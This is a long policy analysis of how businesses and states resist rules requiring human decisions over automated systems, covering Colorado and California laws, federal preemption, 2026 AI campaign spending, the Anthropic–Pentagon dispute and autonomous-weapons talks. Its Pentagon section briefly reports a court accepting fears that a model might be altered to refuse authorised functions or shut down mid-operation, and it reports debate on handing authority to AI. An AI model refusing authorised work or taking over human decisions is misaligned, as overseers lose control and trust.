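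The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw reasonably objected that this promise was not binding and that the attorney general had published no estimate of the rules' cost. The start date was still 1 January 2027 when Zweifel-Keegan described the law on 20 November in *A view from DC* (2026). If that date holds, Coloradans will get a right to human review eleven months later than the 2024 Act first promised. But Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law as well.

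### Two vetoes on driverless trucks

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring a person aboard self-driving trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. The first, Assembly Bill 316, would have required a trained human driver in autonomous vehicles weighing over 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). It passed 36 to 2 in the Senate and 69 to 4 in the Assembly, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*.

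The Teamsters union sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates supported it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), driverless technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, saying that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. He gave a similar reason for vetoing Senate Bill 7 in 2025, pointing to the privacy agency's rules.

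Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare (Carrier Management, 2023), and this veto stood. Newsom alone was able to stop a bill that more than 100 legislators had supported. The main consequence for him was the unions' anger. Lorena Gonzalez, who led the state's labour federation and still does, called the veto shocking.

Legislators sent Newsom a nearly identical bill, Assembly Bill 2286, in 2024. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to "actively prohibit" them. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, but the bill's supporters had not accepted them. Trucking Dive reported that he also thought the bill's timeline was unrealistic because it would have restricted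 driverless trucks for at least the rest of the decade.

After the 2025 veto, McNerney removed the provisions that Newsom had criticised, and Newsom signed the new bill. Supporters of the truck bills had less room to compromise, because a truck either has a person in the cab or doesn't. But they could have accepted an earlier end date or exempted certain roads. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so they can also try again with a new governor, who may see the matter differently.

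### Safety and jobs in the truck dispute

Supporters of the bills argued that a large truck needs someone who can deal with storms and other hazards. Representative Ro Khanna compared a truck without a driver to a plane without a pilot, according to 404 Media. The argument works for a storm that a driver can see coming, but less well for sudden hazards, because, as Wagner describes, drivers take time to regain control.

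Opponents replied that the bill would lock in an "unacceptable status quo for safety". CCJ's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban* reports that they cited nearly 43,000 traffic deaths in 2022. That figure covers all road deaths, and the bill would not have stopped a truck from using self-driving software with a person aboard. If the software is safer than people, the bill could still have led to more deaths indirectly, because paying a driver cancels most of the saving from automation and companies might have bought fewer of these trucks.

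Gonzalez estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California, according to Fortune (2023). The estimate seems to assume an extreme case in which software replaces drivers almost everywhere. But a rule that requires a person in every cab clearly protects jobs, at least while companies keep moving goods by truck. Newsom responded by asking the state's labour agency to recommend ways to limit the harm to workers, according to NewsNation's *FAQ*. This gave drivers much less than the bill would have.

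Neither veto put driverless trucks on the road, because the Department of Motor Vehicles did not allow companies to test heavy autonomous trucks on public roads. On paper, these rules were stricter than the bill. Newsom's vetoes left the department free to relax them and to determine through permit rules, instead of a statute, when a truck may travel without a driver. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the draft rules the department published in 2024 would have introduced permits in phases and kept heavy autonomous trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles an hour.

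### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives proposed barring every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, a much broader measure than a veto of one state bill. The plan would have threatened both Colorado's Act and California's rules without creating a federal right to a human decision. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, although his state had passed the best-known of these laws.

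The proposed moratorium became part of President Trump's main budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it within 24 hours, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it had no chance.

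Republican leaders tried again that winter to pass pre-emption through the annual defence bill, but left it out of the final text. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the second major defeat of the year. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had objected publicly, as had the Republican governors of Florida and Utah, according to PYMNTS.

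On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which needed no votes, to create a task force in the Justice Department that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told federal agencies to review those laws and authorised them to withhold some federal money from states, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). It could not do what the moratorium would have done, because a president has no power to cancel a state law, as Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* points out. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law.

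The administration could still discourage states from passing laws. The Next Web (2026) reports that the White House fought a Republican legislator's bill that covered only developers of the largest AI models and capped penalties at $1 million. According to EPIC, Colorado's Act was another prime target. But Polis and the technology sector had wanted to change the Act long before the order, so it is impossible to say how much the order contributed to the repeal.

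### The patchwork argument

The main argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot reasonably follow a different AI law in every state. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said a "patchwork" of state rules would be a "compliance nightmare", according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). Trump wrote that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something".

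The states' definitions do differ. Suppose a company uses one hiring tool nationwide, and a recruiter in each office considers its scores along with the applicants' files. Colorado's new law would apply if the scores materially influenced the decision. California's privacy rules probably would not, because the recruiter's involvement takes the tool outside their definition. The company has to analyse the same practice twice, and a small firm may find it cheaper to stop using the tool. A company might also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, in which case that state's legislators would in effect be setting hiring rules for employers in other states.

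Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* calls the state laws the only enforceable guardrails against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse. This is overstated, because federal civil rights law applies to hiring tools that discriminate. But no federal statute gives people a general right to have a human review an automated decision, so pre-emption without a replacement would remove that right in states that have created it.

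The patchwork argument is also weaker against human-decision requirements than against other AI laws. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, but an employer can assign a reviewer in Denver without changing anything in Dallas. Employers already follow different state laws on wages and dismissal. Trump's phrase "50 Approvals" also does not fit these requirements, since neither Colorado nor California makes a company get the state's permission before it uses software to help decide whom to hire.

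The complaint about conflicting definitions is a good reason for a national standard, but it does not determine what the standard should contain. Congress could adopt Colorado's right to human review as easily as abolish it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower plan. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably not pre-empt rules on how employers use software, though courts might have to decide what counts as development rather than use.

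Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger AI safety law in 2027 with narrower pre-emption. State laws stay in force until Congress pre-empts them. The difficulty of passing federal legislation usually helps industry, but here it has so far protected the rules that industry wanted to remove.

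### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending can affect a bill indirectly, by helping to choose the legislators who vote on it and frightening those already in office. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI campaign groups, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, so both networks depend on AI industry funding.

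The published totals cover different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by September, including Anthropic's donations and money the groups had not yet spent. The $250 million figure in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is mostly spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

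*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of campaign spending, based on federal filings up to 6 November. Groups that favoured light regulation had spent $27.9 million on campaigns for and against candidates, and groups that wanted stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines spending by Public First and its allies with spending by populist groups that campaigned against industry-friendly candidates.

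Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates won in safe seats, but they would almost certainly have won without its help.

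The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates the populist groups opposed in the general election lost, but Gage warns against reading much into this because most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's losses.

A primary election is a better test because the candidates belong to the same party. In a June primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

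### How far AI influenced the vote

Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the election, which may be because they asked different questions. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Someone who votes mainly because of prices can still call data centres a major factor, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill.

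Hashim concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, which is strong evidence of their views on data centres but very weak evidence of whether they think a person should review a dismissal. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then had records favouring AI. But this is little evidence that those records hurt them unless such records were less common among Republicans who kept their seats.

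The results may matter more for their effect on politicians' fears. A legislator who expects Leading the Future to spend millions against her has a reason to avoid AI bills, even if the money would not change the outcome of her race. Hashim thinks members of Congress will now be less afraid of the network. The group still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

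## Whether firms defend the status quo or promote a rival norm

CalChamber told California's legislators that there should be a human in the loop, yet it opposed Senate Bill 947 even after legislators narrowed it. Whether that makes the chamber a norm antipreneur depends partly on which status quo it was defending. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield clearly distinguishes entrepreneurs from antipreneurs only where existing arrangements are entrenched. Here both sides can claim to defend the status quo, since people have long made decisions about dismissals and loans, but little American law has required that a person make them.

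An employer that buys software to make dismissal decisions changes the practice but relies on the law staying as it is. A union that wants the law to require a human decision is seeking a legal change to preserve the existing practice.

The legal status quo is more useful to defend than long practice. If a legislature does nothing, employers can go on automating, because they don't need its approval to buy software. Long practice gives campaigners only the argument that people have always made these decisions, which weakens as automated decisions become ordinary. In ten years, an employer may be able to say truthfully that software has always decided dismissals at its warehouse.

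The positions are reversed in Europe, so the same organisation can defend existing law in one place and challenge it in another. The Business Software Alliance opposed Senate Bill 947 in Sacramento and urged governments in Brussels to keep the Digital Omnibus ambitious. In both cases it wanted fewer restrictions on its members. "Antipreneur" therefore describes an organisation's position in a particular dispute better than the organisation itself.

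Bloomfield's spectrum has no obvious place for an actor who tries to weaken an existing norm. Ogunranti (2024) calls such actors saboteurs in *Norm Contestation in the BHR Field*, a study of companies and human rights standards. The role fits the attempt to loosen Article 22, but "saboteur" suggests bad faith, and some of the Commission's supporters had reasonable objections to the strict reading of "necessary".

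### From outright opposition to a rival standard

Few businesses in these disputes behaved like pure antipreneurs, who reject any change. The driverless truck companies that opposed California's bills come closest, because they objected to having a person in every cab and not merely to how the bills defined one. But their side also called the existing number of road deaths unacceptable, which is unusual for defenders of the status quo. They wanted to keep the law open to driverless trucks so they could change how freight moves.

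CalChamber and the software alliance look more like creative resisters. They accepted some human involvement and bargained over which software the rules covered, when a person had to review its output and how much work the review required. Some of their demands would have refined the rule, such as the request that legislators define "primarily". Others would have kept it from having much effect. CalChamber wanted the mere ability to overturn a decision to count as human involvement, which would have let a company comply without anyone looking at the case.

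Others in the industry promote automation as the better standard. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) describes their argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person. They think self-driving cars, for example, should largely replace human drivers if statistics show that the cars are safer.

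The claim that refusing to automate would be unethical, unlike the claim that automation is cheaper, implies a rival norm that whoever or whatever decides best should decide. Its supporters are therefore closest to Bloomfield's competitor entrepreneurs. The fit is imperfect because competitor entrepreneurs come from largely the same normative community as the campaigners. A supporter who wants fewer wrongful deaths shares the aims of a campaigner who relies on accuracy, but disagrees more fundamentally with one who thinks that even a correct dismissal by software wrongs the worker.

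### What AI leaders said in November 2026

Mills reported on 25 November that executives at rival companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some employees there think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, according to people familiar with internal discussions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

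The article also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that society would need time to adapt. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Together, these remarks support a norm of human authority for some decisions and a different standard for others.

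Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving it more authority would be more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more automation is "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. But he would accept limits on AI that builds other AI too autonomously, and thought some deployments might need to slow or stop to protect jobs, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

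Amodei's distinction is useful, but how it applies to ordinary employment decisions is unclear. Dismissing a warehouse worker is both a task that software can complete and an exercise of authority over a person. Amodei could let software make that decision without contradicting his opposition to rule by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

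The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Altman called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

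All of them also had commercial reasons to support human control publicly. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash. Anthropic had gone public only the week before. These reasons make their statements weak evidence of how the companies will act, though the statements may still be sincere. OpenAI and Microsoft belong to the software alliance that opposed Senate Bill 947. An association's letter does not show what each member thinks, and a person could support human control of superintelligence while disliking a particular employment law. Still, Altman's remarks do not amount to support for requiring human review of dismissals.

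Companies also change their positions, so a label based on what a company did in 2024 may be wrong by 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, OpenAI went from calling for regulation to lobbying against a safety provision, and by September 2026 was asking for mandatory national safety requirements. There are precedents in other fields. *Business and human rights* (2013) examines how companies that had violated human rights norms came to promote them.

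### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is stronger evidence of a company's position because taking that position harmed the company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

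The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in such decisions and that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

Here too, each side could claim the status quo. Amodei said that the company's contracts had never included either use, while the Pentagon relied on what the law already allowed. The Pentagon argued that officials, not a supplier, should decide how to use the technology. It did not argue that machines should decide whom to kill, so it opposed this particular limit and only indirectly opposed human authority over weapons.

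Amodei's own support for human authority was conditional. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough and proper guardrails did not exist, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability. Reliable systems with guardrails would remove most of his stated objection. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill wants a stricter norm. Anthropic acted as a norm entrepreneur, but for a rule that might last only until the technology improves.

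In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, using two different laws. The courts have so far disagreed about it:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about overly constrained models shutting down during military operations.

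In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) reports that the appeals court also accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither settles whether a person must approve an attack.

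Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even if that figure is too high, refusing a large customer is better evidence of commitment than a statement on social media. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA criticised the appeals ruling for increasing uncertainty among government contractors. That criticism defends companies' freedom to set their own terms, and CCIA could also oppose a law requiring human review without contradicting itself.

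### How companies influence policy

The best-known study of the channels companies use to influence policy is now mostly of historical interest. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture. They define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying alone does not count.

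| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting influences which questions policymakers consider, while advocacy covers direct participation in making policy, such as commenting on a draft. Academic and media capture work through researchers and journalists who in turn influence officials. Cultural capture through status can occur when officials defer to people from prestigious companies.

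The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI, and they did not study human-decision requirements. Still, most of the experts worried mainly about weak rules or none, which matches what happened in California. They gave examples from the EU's AI Act, where companies had tried to widen an exemption and narrow the definition of an advanced model. Under the older theory of capture, by contrast, large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

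Ogunranti puts more weight on how institutions treat companies. He attributes companies' influence over human rights standards to a United Nations process that treats them as partners in setting the standards, and he wants it to treat them as regulated parties instead. His argument may also apply to AI, though regulators still need to know what compliance would involve. Without employers' comments, California's legislators might not have noticed that one draft could expose confidential witness statements.

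Companies can also change who decides without influencing any official. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", until nobody can refuse. They write mainly about the most advanced AI, but their account also fits an employer that buys software to rank workers, then has software recommend dismissals, and eventually stops checking the recommendations. A study that looked only at lobbying would miss all of these steps.

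### Objections to the label

Bloomfield means "antipreneur" to be neutral, but readers may take it as an accusation. An employer might oppose mandatory review because it expects reviewers to introduce more errors than they correct, and for some systems it would be right. Calling that employer an obstacle to a norm makes it easy to ignore its argument. Classifying people by whether they criticise oversight rules would also put Green in the wrong group.

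The label can also lead people to infer motives from positions. Companies that sell or use scoring software profit from weak rules, so their objections are easy to dismiss as pretexts, but cities, counties and schools also objected to letting workers sue under Senate Bill 947. The Teamsters had an interest in keeping drivers' jobs when they sponsored the truck bills. That interest is a reason to check their safety argument more carefully, as it is with the companies' objections, but it does not make the argument false.

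Wei and colleagues give a similar warning about accusations that industry has captured American AI policy. Most of their interviewees did not think it had, and the researchers considered such accusations premature while debates continued. They also doubted the sincerity of some companies that accused others of capture.

These problems are a reason to apply the label to conduct in one dispute and to judge the arguments separately. The label is still useful because it identifies who benefits when nothing changes.

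### Evidence that would identify a company's role

Since a company's motives are hard to observe, the most useful evidence is what it does when its stated reasons no longer apply or its position becomes expensive.

| Role | Conduct that fits it | Conduct that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm entrepreneur | Supports a binding human-decision requirement that would cost it money | Drops its support when the costs arrive |
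| Competitor entrepreneur | Tests software against people and returns decisions to people who do better | Keeps automating where software does worse |
| Creative resister | Proposes a weaker rule and accepts it once legislators adopt it | Opposes the weaker rule too |
| Norm antipreneur | Opposes every version, including one that meets its objections | Accepts a rule that changes what it does |

Senate Bill 947 is a partial test, because its opponents won several of the changes they wanted and still opposed it. This puts them somewhat closer to the antipreneur end of the spectrum. But the software alliance did not get the narrower definition and clear threshold it had asked for, so its opposition does not prove that it would reject every bill. A bill that included both would be a better test.

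Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test, requiring no legislation, for companies that say they already support human control. A company should name the person responsible for a decision, give the date the arrangement began, publish a figure that others can check, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop the system. An employer could, for example, publish how many dismissals its reviewers examined and how many they changed. Such evidence would also address Amodei's complaint about slogans, and the test applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

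Trade associations make a firm's position harder to identify, because a company can support human oversight in public while its association opposes a bill on its behalf. At a hearing, legislators could ask the association's largest members whether they agree with its letter opposing the bill and what wording they would accept.

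## Whether resistance can stop a norm before it spreads

If most legislators wait for others to go first, opponents of human-decision requirements could stop them from spreading by defeating just a few early bills. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example.

### How one refusal can stop a cascade

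In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to act when only one other person has, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

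More generally, let *N*(*k*) be the number of people whose threshold is *k* or lower. The riot grows as long as *N*(*k*) is greater than *k* and stops when the two are equal. In the first crowd, *N*(*k*) is always one more than *k* until everyone has joined. In the second, *N*(1) is 1, so the riot stops at one person.

Timing matters a great deal in this model. Raising one person's threshold by one near the start would have kept 99 people out of the riot. Raising a threshold from 50 to 51 would have stopped it at 50 people, and raising one from 99 to 100 would have stopped it at 99, keeping out only one person.

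Legislatures plausibly have thresholds too. A state that waits can copy tested wording, see whether employers leave, and point to its neighbours to reassure nervous legislators. An industry with a limited lobbying budget should therefore spend most of it on the first few states. Delaying a law might be enough, because legislators who want to see results can't learn from a law that hasn't taken effect, as with Colorado's postponed right of appeal.

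But the model's dramatic result depends on perfectly spaced thresholds. If two people in the square had a threshold of 1, raising one person's threshold would change nothing. American states with similar politics probably have similar thresholds, so opponents would have to hold back several states at once.

Supporters can also try again, whereas Granovetter's crowd gets only one chance. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing each year and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten years in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Opponents have to win every year, and supporters only once, as when Senate Bill 947 became law a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor. (A law's opponents can try again too, by seeking its repeal.)

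A scandal can lower many thresholds at once, and some legislatures act for their own reasons without waiting for others. If any other person in the second crowd broke a window for a private reason, two people would have acted, the two with thresholds of 2 would join them, and eventually the whole crowd would riot. A cascade that is easy to stop can be just as easy to restart, so opponents who rely on stopping a norm early have to do so repeatedly.

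### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The longest test of organised resistance to human authority over machines concerns autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes these as systems that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

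The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting this. In the threshold model, a cascade begins when the first person breaks a window, whatever the others think. No cascade can begin in the convention, because even the most willing state cannot adopt anything there until the least willing state agrees.

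The talks have still produced some agreement. By 2019 the parties had accepted that humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to these weapons. They also agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions on their use, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Many states now favour a two-tier arrangement, which would ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restrict the rest.

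The main argument against a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is that existing law is enough. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States preferred something closer to guidelines, with support from Russia, India and Turkey. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a commander who launches an indiscriminate drone breaks it. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law places duties on states and people, not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable when a machine picks the target. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, set out this disagreement in March 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

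Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, as the opponents say, but it does not specify how much a person must know about a particular target, or how long a drone may search before somebody checks again. One army could review every target and another none, and both could claim to comply. A rule on human control would settle at least part of what the law leaves open.

The United States has also objected to international control of the technology itself. In 2025 it voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged a three-day meeting. It said the resolution risked creating a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

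Much of the bargaining has been about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on discussing only "lethal" weapons, while most states feared that this word would exempt systems that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that perform all three tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, because they reasonably worried that a looser definition would include ordinary guided missiles.

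The states also disagreed about whether the law already required "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase most of them liked. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross thought that humanitarian law implied such a requirement, so an army that gave up control would be breaking the law. The United States denied that the law required control and judgment, and considered them useful guidance.

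### What the objectors removed in September 2026

The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a provision requiring people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

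Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other cuts to the final report, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of the weapons. The report also refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law, which leaves out human rights law and therefore much of what police might do with such systems.

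The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The United States had disputed this a year earlier, so supporters of a treaty made some progress on the principle. But the objectors deleted the most specific duty that would have put the principle into practice. A commander could argue that she exercised judgment when she launched a drone over an area of several square kilometres, even if nobody checked the target it then selected.

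### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and Austria has led ones on autonomous weapons there since 2023. The table gives the votes of the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

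Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that a norm may be close to tipping when a third of all states support it. Support for binding negotiations is a better measure of this than votes for these resolutions, because voting for them commits a government to very little. More than four-fifths of states support the resolutions, but the 2025 text asked the parties in Geneva to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", and no state that voted for it had to change its weapons. By September 2026, 76 states, or about 39% of UN members, had called for binding negotiations.

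The most important change in the table is that the United States switched from voting for to voting against in a single year. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of US administration, and also to international tensions and objections to the wording. Both countries develop advanced military AI, so unlike Burundi, they are critical states for this norm.

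The number of states in favour has since stayed about the same. The Assembly's committee vote in 2024 had 161 states in favour, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 in the equivalent vote in autumn 2026.

### The review conference and the missed deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. News reports differ on whether he wanted negotiations started or finished by then, but states did neither. Their last chance was the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to start negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

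Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates spent the week in informal talks. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) attributes this account to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority supported them early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank.

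| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
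| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. In his account of the last hours, however, only Russia objects to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had helped weaken earlier drafts, but this is thin evidence that it would have vetoed the 2:00 text. Russia's refusal was enough to block that text, so the United States did not have to decide.

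Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced principles but no rule requiring a person to approve a target. States agreed to work on an instrument by 2028, which is more than some objectors wanted, but they left open whether it would be binding, and any one of them can still veto it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

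### Antipreneurs in Geneva

*Antipreneurial behavior in conflict over norms*, a student thesis, applies the antipreneur concept to these talks. It finds that the states opposing a preventive ban blocked formal negotiations and argued that legal reviews of new weapons, in which a government checks whether a weapon it plans to use would break the law, were enough. The same states also argued that AI could help militaries obey humanitarian law, for example because better sensors might spare civilians.

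These tactics match Bloomfield's account of how defenders argue. The claim about civilians challenges the idea that there is a problem, and the claim about weapons reviews challenges the need for a new solution. According to the thesis, the campaigners were increasingly on the defensive.

The thesis also identifies states whose ambivalent behaviour fits neither role. China is a likely example. It abstained on the 2025 resolution, which the United States and Russia voted against, and argued for keeping the word "lethal". Ambivalent states matter in a consensus forum because a state that objects alone faces worse diplomatic consequences than one with tacit support from others.

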